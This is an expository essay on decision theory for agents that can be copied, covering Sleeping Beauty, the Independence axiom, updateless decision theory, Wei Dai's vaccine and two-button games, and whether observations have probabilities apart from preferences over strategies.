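# Probabilities of Observations and Probabilities of Strategies for Agents That Can Be Copied

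## Observations, copies and strategies

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it does not know everything that bears on the outcome. Most of the theory assumes that an agent acts in one place at a time, but a computer program can run in several places at once. Suppose someone starts the same program on two machines in different rooms, and both machines show it the same screen. Neither run can tell which room it is in. What is the probability that a given run is in the first room, and does the program need that number to choose well?

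Philosophers of belief, game theorists who study forgetful players, and contributors to the forum LessWrong have all written about such cases. They use the same few concepts, most of which come from everyday human choices.

### Expected utility and strategies

The usual standard of good choice is expected utility. A utility is a number that measures how much an agent prefers an outcome. The expected utility of an act is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the probability of that outcome if the agent performs the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. Carrying the umbrella has utility 5 in any weather, getting wet has utility 0, and a dry walk without the umbrella has utility 10. Taking the umbrella therefore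 has expected utility 5 and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it.

The 0.6 is a prior, a probability that the agent holds before it observes anything. An observation is what an agent perceives at a point where it must act. Give the walker a forecast that is right nine times in ten, in wet weather and dry alike, and she has two possible observations, "rain" and "dry". A strategy (many writers say "policy") is a rule that assigns an action to every observation. Two observations and two actions make four strategies:

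| Strategy | On "rain" | On "dry" | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always carry | take | take | 2.9 + 2.1 = 5.0 |
| Follow the forecast | take | leave | 2.9 + 3.6 = 6.5 |
| Defy the forecast | leave | take | 0.4 + 2.1 = 2.5 |
| Never carry | leave | leave | 0.4 + 3.6 = 4.0 |

The forecast is "rain" with probability 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58, so taking the umbrella on that forecast contributes 0.58 × 5 = 2.9. Leaving it behind on that forecast has value only when the day is dry, which contributes 0.4 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.4. The same method gives the figures for "dry".

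The walker could also decide without the table. If she reads "rain", she can revise her probability of rain from 0.6 to 0.54/0.58, or about 0.93. Leaving the umbrella is then worth about 0.7 and taking it is worth 5, so she takes it. If she reads "dry", the same calculation leads her to leave it. Deciding after each forecast leads to the same behaviour as choosing the whole strategy in advance, because what she does on one forecast doesn't affect her payoff on the other.

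The program in two rooms fits the same scheme, with the addition of copies. Wei Dai's 2009 post *Towards a New Decision Theory* treats an agent as a program S that receives an input X, containing all its memories and sensory data, and returns an output Y. Each place or time at which S runs on X is a copy, and every copy returns the same Y. Since a strategy has a single entry for the shared screen, it cannot assign different actions to the two rooms. It can assign a probability to each action, and each copy may then toss its own coin, so the two may act differently by chance.

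Suppose that pressing a button earns 3 points in the first room and loses 1 point in the second, and that the program aims to maximize its total score. Pressing yields 2 and not pressing yields 0, so in this game the program can choose without using the probability of being in either room. An agent that assigns 1/2 to each room makes the same choice, since 1/2 × 3 − 1/2 × 1 is positive.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

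The walker does not know whether the actual world is a possible world where it rains or one where it stays dry, which is ordinary uncertainty. A program might know every fact about both rooms and still not know which room it is in. This is called indexical uncertainty, after words such as "I", "here" and "now", whose reference depends on who uses them, where and when. Many philosophers prefer the name self-locating uncertainty, and they represent it with what David Lewis called centered possible worlds. A centered world is a possible world together with a marked individual and a marked time.

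In *Indexical Uncertainty*, the economist Robin Hanson (2006) argued that an analysis of an agent's reasonable beliefs has to include the possibilities that the agent itself cannot exclude. He was replying to a mailing-list correspondent who had told him that he could no more have been Napoleon than the number 3 could have been the number 7. That objection suggests that there is nothing here to be uncertain about. Hanson's reply seems right, and it is reason enough to put the two rooms into the model as separate possibilities, but it does not settle what number, if any, belongs to each.

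### Sleeping Beauty

The standard test case, the Sleeping Beauty problem, combines both kinds of uncertainty. Elga (2000), in *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem*, credits the name to Robert Stalnaker, who had met such examples in unpublished work by Arnold Zuboff. Researchers put Beauty to sleep for two days and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that makes her forget that waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. Her wakings all feel alike. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

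One answer is 1/2, because Beauty already knew that the coin was fair and that she would wake. This answer follows from halfing, a rule that keeps the prior probability of each world in which the observation occurs (rescaling if the observation rules some worlds out), then divides it equally among the copies in that world. Heads keeps its probability of 1/2, all of it on Monday, while the 1/2 for tails splits into 1/4 for Monday and 1/4 for Tuesday. The probability that today is Monday is therefore 3/4.

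The other answer is 1/3. Over many repetitions of the experiment, about a third of all wakings would follow heads. This answer follows from thirding, the rule that gives each situation a credence proportional to the expected number of times the agent is in it. That expected number is 1/2 for each of Beauty's three situations (heads and Monday, tails and Monday, tails and Tuesday), so each gets credence 1/3, and the probability that today is Monday is 2/3.

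In general, if p(w) is the prior probability of a world w and n(w) is the number of copies in w that make the observation, thirding gives each copy in w the credence p(w) / Σ p(v)n(v), where the sum runs over all worlds v. Halfing gives it p(w) / (n(w) × Σ p(v)), where the sum covers only the worlds in which the observation occurs. Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, calls halfing the self-sampling assumption and thirding the self-indication assumption, the other common names for the two positions. The self-sampling assumption also requires a choice of "reference class", the set of observers among whom the agent might find itself. Armstrong takes the class to be the wakings in the experiment, which gives the halfing figures.

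Elga argues for 1/3 without appealing to repetition. If Beauty learned that the coin had landed tails, she would have no reason to favour Monday over Tuesday, so the two tails situations deserve equal credence. The researchers could toss the coin after the Monday waking without changing anything Beauty experiences. If she then learned that it was Monday, her credence in heads ought to be 1/2, because the coin is fair and nobody has tossed it yet. Heads-and-Monday therefore deserves the same credence as tails-and-Monday, so all three situations deserve credence 1/3.

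Elga acknowledges that, on his view, Beauty's credence in heads falls from 1/2 on Sunday to 1/3 on Monday, although she has learned nothing in between about which world is actual. He explains the change by saying that her own position in time has become relevant to the question. A halfer avoids that shift, but when Beauty learns that it is Monday, ordinary updating moves her credence in heads from 1/2 to (1/2)/(3/4) = 2/3, even if the toss is still to come. Armstrong describes the disagreement as a conflict between three attractive claims. Credence in heads should be 1/2 on waking, it should be 1/2 after learning that it is Monday, and the ordinary rule of updating should connect the two, but no assignment satisfies all three. Long-run frequencies do not settle the matter either, since heads accounts for a third of the wakings and half of the experiments, and somebody has to decide which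 to count. Nick Bostrom's *Sleeping beauty and self-location* rejects both answers and offers a hybrid of them.

The dispute also affects the probability of being in a given room when the number of copies is uncertain. If the program certainly runs in both rooms, halfing and thirding both give 1/2 for the first room. In a variant that Armstrong takes from Bostrom, a coin decides the number of copies. Heads puts one copy in the first room, and tails puts one in each room. Halfing then gives 3/4 for the first room, and thirding gives 2/3.

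### The Independence axiom

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the classic argument for maximising expected utility in 1944. They showed that an agent whose preferences among lotteries satisfy a few conditions behaves as if it were maximising expected utility. The condition that matters most here is Independence. In the form that Wei Dai uses in *indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence* (2009), for any C, an agent prefers A to B if and only if it prefers the lottery "A with probability p, otherwise C" to the lottery "B with probability p, otherwise C".

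Suppose someone would rather go to Cardiff than to Bangkok, and she can choose between two tickets on the same coin toss. The first gives her a trip to Cardiff on heads and Amsterdam on tails. The second gives her Bangkok on heads and Amsterdam on tails. Independence implies that she should prefer the first ticket, and that she should still prefer it if tails meant a broken leg on both tickets instead of a trip to Amsterdam.

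The case for the axiom is that only one side of the coin comes up. If it lands heads, nobody gets the tails prize, and if it lands tails, the two tickets pay the same. Dai argues that because only one possible world is actual, what an agent prefers in one world should not depend on what occurs in the others. Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle, which plays the corresponding role in his theory of choice without given probabilities, rests on much the same idea. The axiom also lets an agent value the consequences of a choice in each world separately and then add the values, as in the umbrella table, which added a figure for "rain" to a figure for "dry".

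People do violate Independence, and not obviously because they are confused. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives a version of an example by the economist Maurice Allais with a hundred numbered tickets. Many people prefer $2,400 for certain to a lottery that pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on one. If the $2,400 on those 66 tickets is replaced with nothing in both options, the choice is between $2,400 on 34 tickets and $2,500 on 33, and many of the same people now prefer the $2,500. Because both options changed in the same way, the switch violates Independence. Defenders of the switch say that a tiny chance of nothing feels different when the alternative is a sure gain. Their objection is about attitudes to risk and does not challenge the premise that only one outcome is actual. Copying puts that premise in doubt, since both rooms exist.

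### Three decision theories

Independence concerns how to score an option once its possible outcomes have probabilities. The 2026 post *the entangled dimensions of decision theory* argues that which probabilities to use for a given option is a separate question. The standpoint from which the agent does the scoring is another. Three theories disagree on these questions.

According to causal decision theory, an agent should choose the act with the best expected causal effects, holding fixed whatever the act does not cause. In *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, Joyce (2009) writes the value of an act A as U(A) = Σ P(K)u(A, K), where each K is a hypothesis about how the things the agent cares about depend on what it does.

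Under evidential decision theory, an agent should choose the action with the highest expected utility, given that the agent takes it. The expected utility of an action A weights each outcome o by the conditional probability P(o | A), so it can be higher because of something that A indicates but does not cause.

Under updateless decision theory, which grew out of Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory*, an agent should find the strategy that is best by its prior and do what that strategy prescribes, without first updating the prior on its observation. In McAllister's formal statement (*Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, 2011), the agent computes the expected utility of every mapping from inputs to outputs, picks the best mapping f*, and returns f*(X) when it receives input X.

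Causal and evidential decision theory disagree about Newcomb's problem. A predictor who is right nine times in ten has put $1 million in a closed box if she expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if she expected the agent to also take an open box containing $1,000. Evidential decision theory recommends taking only the closed box because it treats the choice as evidence of what the predictor did. If dollars are utilities, taking only the closed box is then worth 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000, while taking both is worth 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000. Causal decision theory recommends taking both because the choice does not affect what is in the closed box, and taking both brings $1,000 more whatever it contains.

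Similarly, when a program knows it has a copy, its output is excellent evidence of what the other run returns but does not cause it. For this reason, as Armstrong points out, choosing between halfing and thirding does not by itself determine how Beauty should act. An evidential agent that halves generally makes the same decisions as a causal agent that thirds, so an observer could not infer either the credence or the decision theory from behaviour alone.

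The updateless agent has a prior over worlds but never needs to ask which room it is in. In 2009 Vladimir Nesov, replying to Dai's post on Independence, wondered whether the doubt about the probability of being in a particular room also applies to other observations. The umbrella case, for example, assumed that the forecast "rain" has probability 0.58. Does that number mean anything to an agent that only compares whole strategies? If not, can strategies have probabilities instead?

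## Why the probability of being one copy does not fit expected utility

Nesov's question about ordinary observations grew out of a narrower doubt of Dai's, only about the probability of being in one place rather than another. The *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* dates his post, *indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence*, to 7 June 2009, about two months before he introduced updateless decision theory. Dai had been thinking about copies and probability since at least 1997, when the timeline lists a mailing-list message titled "copying related probability question". He had searched the web for "indexical uncertainty" and "Axiom of Independence" together and found nothing, so he asked readers whether he was the first to notice a problem or was missing something.

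### Averaging over places

Independence lets an agent score an option in each possible world separately and then average the results. Dai asked what happens to this procedure when the possibilities are two places in the same world. Suppose an agent knows that she has a clone and gives probability r to being the original. Following the usual pattern, she would value an act at

r × (utility of its consequences at the original's location) + (1 − r) × (utility of its consequences at the clone's location).

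Each bracket needs a value of its own, and Dai described two ways it can lack one. First, one copy's act may physically change what the other copy's act brings about, so the consequences of the act here are not definite until the agent knows what the other copy does. Second, the acts may be physically separate, but how much the agent wants something here may depend on whether her counterpart already has it. In this second case the act here has definite consequences, but the agent can't assign them a utility without knowing what her counterpart has.

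Neither difficulty arises in the game where a button earns 3 points in one room and loses 1 in the other. The agent wants the highest total, and a point in one room is worth the same whatever happens in the other. Dai claims that nothing guarantees this in general.

One repair is to count all the consequences of an act, wherever they occur. Dai argued that the location probability then doesn't affect the result. If both copies are sure to act alike, pressing a given button leads to the same world whichever copy the agent is. If that world has utility U and the agent has probability r of being the first copy, the average is rU + (1 − r)U, which equals U for every value of r.

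Dai made a similar point about the lotteries in the axiom. In "A with probability p, otherwise C", A and C normally describe two different possible worlds. If p is the probability of being at a location, A and C cannot be complete descriptions of what happens, because a single world would then have two different histories. He thought they could not be local descriptions either, because a world has no sharp boundaries between locations. That last step is weak, since two sealed rooms have boundaries sharp enough for most purposes. The argument depends instead on the interactions, and it needs examples of them.

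### The vaccine game

Dai added an example after a reader complained that the post had no meaningful one. Someone copies an agent in her sleep, and the original and the clone wake in identical rooms, each with three buttons. Button A gives vaccine A to whoever presses it, and button B gives her vaccine B. Button C gives vaccine A to the original and vaccine B to the clone. The agent wants at least one of the two copies to receive an effective vaccine, so she presses C.

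Dai gave no probabilities. Suppose that exactly one of the vaccines works and that each is equally likely to be the one. The options then compare as follows:

| What both copies do | Vaccines they receive | Chance that at least one copy gets a working vaccine | Chance that a given copy gets one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press A | both A | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Press B | both B | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Each toss a fair coin between A and B | different half the time | 3/4 | 1/2 |
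| Press C | one A, one B | 1 | 1/2 |

As the last column shows, a copy who looks only at what happens to her has no reason to prefer any of the four options. Changing the utilities of "I receive vaccine A" and "I receive vaccine B" would not help. On the local method, the value of pressing C is an average of those two utilities, with weights r and 1 − r, so it can't exceed both of them. No choice of utilities or r therefore gives C a higher value than both A and B, although C is plainly better than either.

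When another reader asked what this had to do with Independence, Dai answered with a substitution. The axiom holds for any third option, so he first put vaccine A in that place and then vaccine B. Since each of the resulting comparisons has to agree with the plain comparison between A and B, they have to agree with each other:

pA + (1 − p)A is better than pB + (1 − p)A if and only if pA + (1 − p)B is better than pB + (1 − p)B.

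Here p is the probability of being the original, so the p term describes what the original receives and the 1 − p term what the clone receives. In the left-hand statement, the clone has vaccine A in both cases. Giving the original A yields a success chance of 1/2, while giving her B yields 1, so the statement is false. In the right-hand statement, the clone has vaccine B in both cases. Giving the original A now yields a success chance of 1, while giving her B yields 1/2, so this statement is true and the equivalence fails.

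The derivation does not need to assume a preference for A over B. Independence requires the preference in both mixed comparisons to match the preference in the plain one, whichever option that favors, and here the preferences in the two mixed comparisons are opposite. This answers a commenter's objection that the derivation assumes a preference for A over B, which Dai himself had called meaningless.

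A more serious worry is that the notation in Dai's formula treats a distribution of vaccines over two people as though it were a lottery. A lottery between A and B ordinarily means that only one of them happens, whereas "the original receives A and the clone receives B" describes one outcome in which both happen. But an agent makes the same substitution when she treats the probability of being the original like the probability of rain, so the formula is a fair argument against treating it that way. It does not show that someone who presses C violates Independence when she compares complete outcomes.

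### Whether a better description removes the problem

The commenter cousin_it retold the vaccine game as an experiment with two subjects in separate rooms. Each has buttons labelled "1", "2" and "my room number". Neither knows her own room number, but both know that their room numbers differ, and each wins $100 if their presses correspond to different numbers. He asked what was so interesting about it.

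Dai replied that the paradox disappears in this version because game theory already accounts for interactions between players. He was criticising the standard practice of assigning a probability to each location and then maximising expected utility as usual. The solution to cousin_it's game does not use the probability of being in room 1, so Dai asked whether that probability means anything.

Game theory solves the problem without the disputed probability, which supports Dai's complaint but also makes it less alarming. Two ordinary players could win by agreeing beforehand that one will press "1" and the other "2", but copies with identical observations cannot divide those roles without a random device. "My room number" is the only button that guarantees a win when both copies press it.

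Another commenter said that location probabilities are meaningful but had cancelled out in this game. The commenter thought the general case belongs to evolutionary game theory, which studies how types of behaviour spread through a population. The frequency of each type would correspond to the probability of a location, and reproductive success to utility. Dai asked to see the method applied to Sleeping Beauty. The commenter answered that Beauty's problem needs no game theory, because its branches do not interact and ordinary expected utility handles any scheme of rewards. That may be right about Beauty, but the analogy still had no worked example that needed a location probability.

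Several readers denied that an agent could still be uncertain about its location once it had described the world properly. One compared a description that omits the agent's location to unfinished homework. Someone else objected that this avoids the question. If a person's mind ran on a computer, an operator could give it perfect amnesia, and it would then not know where it was. Requiring agents to know their location just excludes such cases.

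A better version of the proposal includes the agent's location in each possible state without claiming that she knows it. Centered worlds do this by treating "this world, as the original" and "this world, as the clone" as separate states. To score button A in the state where she is the original, though, the agent still has to know what the clone presses. She could add the clone's press to the state, but the clone runs the same reasoning and will press whatever she presses. That part of the state therefore varies with her choice, and causal and evidential decision theory disagree about whether she may treat it as fixed.

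### The two-button game

In the vaccine game, only the agent's preferences connect the two rooms. A contributor to the thread proposed a game with a physical connection, in which one press might destroy the $1,000 that a later press would collect. The example mostly caused confusion about the order of the acts, and another commenter replaced it with a cleaner one.

An agent enters a room with two buttons. Button X pays $100 with probability p each time she presses it. Button Y pays $150 with the same probability p, but it can pay only once. After she presses a button, the experimenters erase her memory and send her in again, and the second visit feels exactly like the first. Unless she can randomise, she presses the same button both times.

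Pressing X twice is worth 2p × $100, or 200p dollars. Pressing Y twice pays $150 unless both presses fail, and both fail with probability (1 − p)². Its value is therefore 150(1 − (1 − p)²) = 300p − 150p² dollars. The advantage of Y over X is

300p − 150p² − 200p = 100p − 150p² = 50p(2 − 3p) dollars,

which is positive only when p is below 2/3.

| p | X on both visits | Y on both visits |
|---|---|---|
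| 0.2 | $40.00 | $54.00 |
| 0.5 | $100.00 | $112.50 |
| 2/3 | $133.33 | $133.33 |
| 0.9 | $180.00 | $148.50 |

Independence appears to imply that Y is better for every p above zero. Winning $150 is better than winning $100, so a chance p of $150, with nothing otherwise, should be better than the same chance of $100. The commenter who devised the game pointed out that Y does not pay with probability p, rather than concluding that the axiom was false. Suppose the agent presses Y on both visits and gives probability 1/2 to this being the second. The chance that Y has already paid is then p/2, so a press pays with probability p(1 − p/2). Two such presses are worth 2 × 150 × p(1 − p/2), which is again 300p − 150p². The lotteries for X and Y therefore have different probabilities of winning, so Independence does not apply to them.

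This calculation is correct, and it even uses the location probability of 1/2. But the factor 1 − p/2 holds only for an agent who presses Y on both visits. If she presses X on the other visit, Y pays with the full probability p. She therefore has to know her strategy before she can calculate the expected payoff from a single press of Y, so she can't find the best strategy by scoring each press separately.

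The case p = 1 is a concrete example of Dai's point about ill-defined consequences. Y is certain to pay the first time the agent presses it and never pays again. If she presses Y on one visit, pressing it on the other adds nothing to her total. Yet the two presses together bring in $150, so any division of that money between the visits is a bookkeeping convention.

Allowing the agent to randomise makes the conflict clearer. At p = 2/3 she is indifferent between always pressing X and always pressing Y, since each is worth $133.33. If she tosses a fair coin on each visit, half the time she will press one button of each kind, which is worth 250p, or $166.67, so her overall expectation rises to $150. Under Independence, a mixture of two equally good options is as good as either of them. This holds if she tosses one coin before the game and follows the result on both visits, which is worth $133.33.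 It fails if she tosses a coin on each visit, because she may then press one button of each kind, which she never does under either pure strategy. Game theorists know the same effect from the puzzle of the absent-minded driver, who cannot tell one motorway exit from the next.

One reader wondered why Dai spoke of indexical uncertainty when the game seemed to be about amnesia, and asked for a version in which each player exists only once. A contributor replied that amnesia is just a standard way to put a mind into the same state in two situations, so that any decision it makes takes effect in both, and that two people who do not know who goes first would work as well. The inventor of the game agreed but noted that each person would then have to estimate how likely the other was to press Y, which depends on the other's estimate of her, and so on without end.

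He avoided the regress by letting the two people share their winnings and agree on a plan. They would never both choose X, because two Xs are worth 200p, while one X and one Y are worth 250p. Two Ys are worth 300p − 150p², which is more than 250p only when p is below 1/3. So the interaction between presses does not come from copying or forgetting. The forgetful agent cannot assign different buttons to the two visits, which lowers the value of her best plan at p = 2/3 from $166.67 to $133.33 without a coin, or to $150 with one.

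### Dai's later concession

Long after the original discussion, a commenter on *indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence* questioned whether the vaccine game conflicted with the axiom. He compared it to the story of a mother who doesn't mind whether her son or her daughter gets a car, but would rather toss a coin than pick one. Her preference seems to violate Independence, because she prefers a mixture to both of the options in it. A defender of the axiom can answer that giving the car by a fair toss is a different outcome from giving it without one. The commenter argued that, similarly, "I receive A or B, and my counterpart receives the opposite" is not a mixture of A and B.

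Dai largely agreed. For an evidential agent, pressing C is strong evidence that the other copy presses C too. Pressing C therefore gives an even chance of "I receive A and she receives B" or "I receive B and she receives A". Pressing A or B gives both copies that vaccine. No lottery between these two outcomes gives the copies different vaccines, so someone who prefers C has not ranked a mixture above its components and does not violate Independence.

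Dai thought he had assumed causal decision theory when he wrote the post because he believed it was the academic mainstream. A causal agent considers only what her own press causes. He suggested that, for her, pressing C amounts to an even chance of receiving A or B, so strictly preferring C would violate Independence. She could avoid the violation by valuing "C has been pressed" as a consequence in itself, but Dai considered that a hack. He tentatively concluded that the vaccine game is more of an argument against causal decision theory than against Independence. He admitted that, after so much time, he was partly guessing at his own reasons.

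The commenter doubted even this, because a causal agent can also expect that the other copy might press C. Dai said he was not sure how to think about the case under causal decision theory. A simple calculation supports the commenter. If the agent thinks the other copy will press C with probability c and is otherwise equally likely to press A or B, then pressing C gives the two copies different vaccines with probability c + (1 − c)/2. Pressing A does so with probability rc + (1 − c)/2, where r is her probability of being the original, and pressing B with probability (1 − r)c + (1 − c)/2. So if she cares what happens to both copies, C is better than A and B whenever c is above zero and r is strictly between 0 and 1, even if she has no preference for C itself.

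Causal decision theory still has a weakness here. If an agent is sure that her counterpart will press A, causal reasoning leads her to press B. Her counterpart reasons identically, so both end up with vaccine B and a success chance of 1/2. An evidential agent compares success chances of 1/2 for A, 1/2 for B and 1 for C, so she presses C whatever she previously expected.

Dai tentatively suggested that the part of his post about physical interaction still works. The two-button game supports the narrower claim that a choice at one location may have no consequences that can be scored separately. It does not refute Independence for complete outcomes, because an agent can still compare the total winnings from each strategy. Dai had concluded in the original post that "probability of being at a location" would need an instrumental meaning, one tied to its use in choice, within some extended decision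 theory. He wrote that until then it was unclear what people were arguing about when they debated such probabilities in Sleeping Beauty or in the simulation argument, which concerns the chance that we live in a computer simulation.

Updateless decision theory went further and removed indexicals. The agent identifies itself by its source code, a string of symbols that means the same thing wherever it occurs. Dai remarked in the later exchange that this seemed a great advance until it occurred to him that people plausibly have indexical values, that is, they care about themselves as such. This difficulty does not appear in the vaccine game because both copies have the same impersonal goal. If instead vaccine A certainly worked, vaccine B certainly didn't, and each copy cared only about her own immunity, a copy would value button C at exactly her probability of being the original. Dai said that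 translating such values into values about the world as a whole may not be straightforward.

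## From copies to ordinary observations

Nesov thought Dai's problem could also arise without copies. In the comments on *indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence*, he traced it to the way a modeller lists the possibilities. There are two ways to list what a pair of copies might do, and only one lets the modeller assign a probability to being the first copy.

### Nine joint decisions or six options

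In the vaccine game, the original and her clone each press one of three buttons. Nesov treats them as two parallel processes. Each process has three options, which makes nine joint decisions, so the most general model has nine elements. These elements can have any probabilities and utilities, depending on the agent's preferences.

Nesov's alternative has only six elements, three for the first process's decision and three for the second's. A joint decision is then a pair, with one element from each triple. Nesov did not write out a formula, but the simplest version gives equal weight to the three options within a triple. The value of a joint decision is then

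r × u₁(option of the first process) + (1 − r) × u₂(option of the second process),

where r is the total weight of the first triple. This is the average over places that Dai had questioned, and r is the probability of being the first process.

The nine-element model has no counterpart to r. "The first process presses A" covers three of the nine elements, so it can have a probability. "I am the first process" does not select any of them, because both processes act in every element.

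The vaccine game needs the larger model. Suppose again that exactly one vaccine works and that each is equally likely to be the one. The chance that at least one copy gets a working vaccine is then:

| | Clone presses A | Clone presses B | Clone presses C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original presses A | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| Original presses B | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Original presses C | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose each entry were the sum of one number for the original's press and one for the clone's. The entries for "both press A" and "both press B" would have the same total as the two entries in which one copy presses A and the other presses B, because the same four numbers go into each total. But the totals are 1 and 2, so the entries cannot all be sums of this kind.

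Nesov treats indexical uncertainty as a constraint on strategies, which must prescribe the same action in indistinguishable situations. Without a random device, the copies can therefore reach only the three diagonal entries, and the best of these is both choosing C.

### Strategies that cover every branch

Nesov then replaced the two processes with two observations. Suppose an agent will observe either o₁ or o₂ and has three possible actions. A strategy assigns an action to each observation, so there are nine strategies. Every strategy covers both observations, just as each joint decision covered both processes, so no set of strategies corresponds to "I observe o₁". Nesov tentatively concluded that a distribution representing preferences over strategies gives no natural way to define the probability of an observation, even in a deterministic world.

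Nesov doubts only that anyone could recover the 0.58 from the walker's preferences over strategies alone. A forecaster may still announce "rain" on 58 days out of 100. In the umbrella example, we used that number in calculating the value of every strategy, whereas here we start with the values and ask whether they determine the number.

The analogy with copies is also imperfect, because both copies exist but the walker sees only one forecast. The usual argument for Independence relies on that difference, and so did Dai's answer to Nesov.

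### When the value of a strategy splits

Dai replied that an agent can assign probabilities to ordinary observations if her preferences over strategies meet certain conditions, mainly that what she prefers in one branch does not depend on what she prefers in another. He set aside problems like counterfactual mugging, in which a predictor rewards an agent for what she would do in a branch that did not occur. Nesov agreed that Dai's condition is exactly what allows the six-element model. Neither proved this claim, but the proof is short.

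Let V(a, b) be the value of the strategy that does a at o₁ and b at o₂. These values must be cardinal, so the sizes of the differences between them matter as well as their order. Preferences among lotteries over strategies can supply such a scale. V is separable if it can be written as v₁(a) + v₂(b). This is possible exactly when the gain from swapping one action for another at o₁ is the same whatever the agent does at o₂.

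One direction is immediate. If V is such a sum, swapping a′ for a at o₁ gains v₁(a) − v₁(a′), and b does not appear in that difference. For the other direction, choose any strategy (a₀, b₀) as a reference point. Then

V(a, b) = V(a₀, b) + [V(a, b) − V(a₀, b)] = V(a₀, b) + [V(a, b₀) − V(a₀, b₀)].

The second step replaces b with b₀ inside the brackets, which the condition allows. The first term now depends only on b and the bracketed expression only on a, so V is a sum of the required kind.

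A general table of values for nine strategies has nine free numbers, while a separable one has only five. v₁ and v₂ take three values each, but one of these six numbers is redundant because adding a constant to every v₁ and subtracting it from every v₂ leaves V unchanged. The gap grows quickly with the number of observations. With ten observations and three actions, there are 59,049 strategies, but 21 numbers determine all their values if V is separable.

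The umbrella example is separable. To give the walker a third action, suppose she can wear a raincoat, which has utility 3 in the rain and 7 in dry weather. The probability that it rains and the forecast is "rain" is 0.54, and the probability that it stays dry and the forecast is "rain" is 0.04. Wearing the coat on that forecast therefore contributes 0.54 × 3 + 0.04 × 7 = 1.9. The rest of the table follows in the same way:

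| | Umbrella on "dry" (2.1) | Coat on "dry" (2.7) | Neither on "dry" (3.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Umbrella on "rain" (2.9) | 5.0 | 5.6 | 6.5 |
| Coat on "rain" (1.9) | 4.0 | 4.6 | 5.5 |
| Neither on "rain" (0.4) | 2.5 | 3.1 | 4.0 |

Switching from the umbrella to the coat on "rain" lowers the value by 1.0 in every column, and switching from the coat to neither lowers it by another 1.5. The figures in brackets are the parts v(o, a), each a product p(o)u(o, a). For the coat on "rain", 1.9 is 0.58 × 3.28, where 0.58 is the probability of the forecast and 3.28 the expected utility of the coat given that forecast. The table alone does not determine this factorisation, since halving p(o) and doubling u(o, a) leaves the product unchanged. But the table does provide a separate quantity for each observation, which Nesov's nine-element model lacked.

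Now suppose that someone reads a program before it runs and gives it 1 unit of utility if its responses to the two observations differ. The program has three possible responses, A, B and C:

| | A on o₂ | B on o₂ | C on o₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A on o₁ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B on o₁ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C on o₁ | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Swapping A for B at o₁ gains 1 if the program does A at o₂, loses 1 if it does B there, and changes nothing if it does C. V is therefore not separable, and doing A at o₁ has no definite value. o₁ may still occur 58 times in 100, but these nine values would be the same if it occurred 5 times in 100.

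This can happen even if the program has ordinary preferences and only tries to get as much reward as possible, in which case it satisfies Independence for rewards. The strategy "A on o₁, B on o₂" earns a reward of 1 whichever observation occurs, and "A on both" earns nothing. The rewards do not separate by observation because the reader of the program makes the program's reward on one observation depend on its response to the other. An agent's own preferences can also connect the branches, even if nothing in the world does, and most of the academic debate about Independence concerns such preferences.

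### Planning in advance and updating

If V is separable, the strategy with the highest v₁(a) + v₂(b) combines the action with the highest v₁ and the action with the highest v₂. The agent can therefore wait for an observation and then pick the best action for it. If v(o, a) is written as p(o)u(o, a), then u and v rank the actions at o in the same order, because p(o) is the same positive number for each of them. Planning and updating therefore agree. On "rain", for example, the umbrella, the coat and neither have conditional expected utilities of about 5, 3.28 and 0.69, and multiplying each by p("rain") = 0.58 gives about 2.9, 1.9 and 0.4.

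Savage's sure-thing principle expresses the same idea. Baccelli and Hartmann (2023), in *The Sure-Thing Principle*, quote his example of a businessman who is considering buying a property before a presidential election. He would buy if he knew the Democrat would win, and also if he knew the Republican would win, so he concludes that he should buy even though he doesn't know who will win. Savage left the principle informal because terms such as "know" would have needed postulates of their own, and he used it to motivate two formal axioms.

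P2 is the axiom that concerns separability. It says that if two acts have the same results unless an event E happens, replacing those shared results with any other shared results does not change the preference between the acts. In the walker's table, this means she must rank the rows the same way in every column. Baccelli and Hartmann show that, for an agent with complete and transitive preferences, P2 is equivalent to a rule of reasoning case by case, like the businessman's. Savage's other axiom from the same source, P3, requires the ranking of consequences to be the same whatever event occurs. An agent whose ranking of two prizes depends on the weather, for example, can satisfy P2 but violates P3.

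P2 is slightly weaker than the condition in the proof above because it constrains only the order of the rows. If V(a, b) were a product of two positive numbers, one for each action, the walker would rank the rows identically in every column, but the gaps between rows could vary. Planning and waiting would still lead to the same choice, so their agreement alone does not show that V is separable. Taking logarithms would turn the product into a sum, but this is legitimate only if the values express only an order.

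Bayes' rule can also be derived from the assumption that planning and updating agree. Suppose the walker can take a bet that costs 0.90 and pays 1 if it rains, and she must decide in advance whether to accept it if the forecast is "rain". Accepting is worth 0.54 × 0.10 − 0.04 × 0.90 = 0.018, so she plans to accept. If the forecast then raised her probability of rain only to 0.8, she would refuse the bet she had planned to accept. To carry out her plans at every price, she must accept below 0.54/0.58 and refuse above it. Her new probability of rain must therefore be 0.54/0.58, or about 0.93, as Bayes' rule requires.

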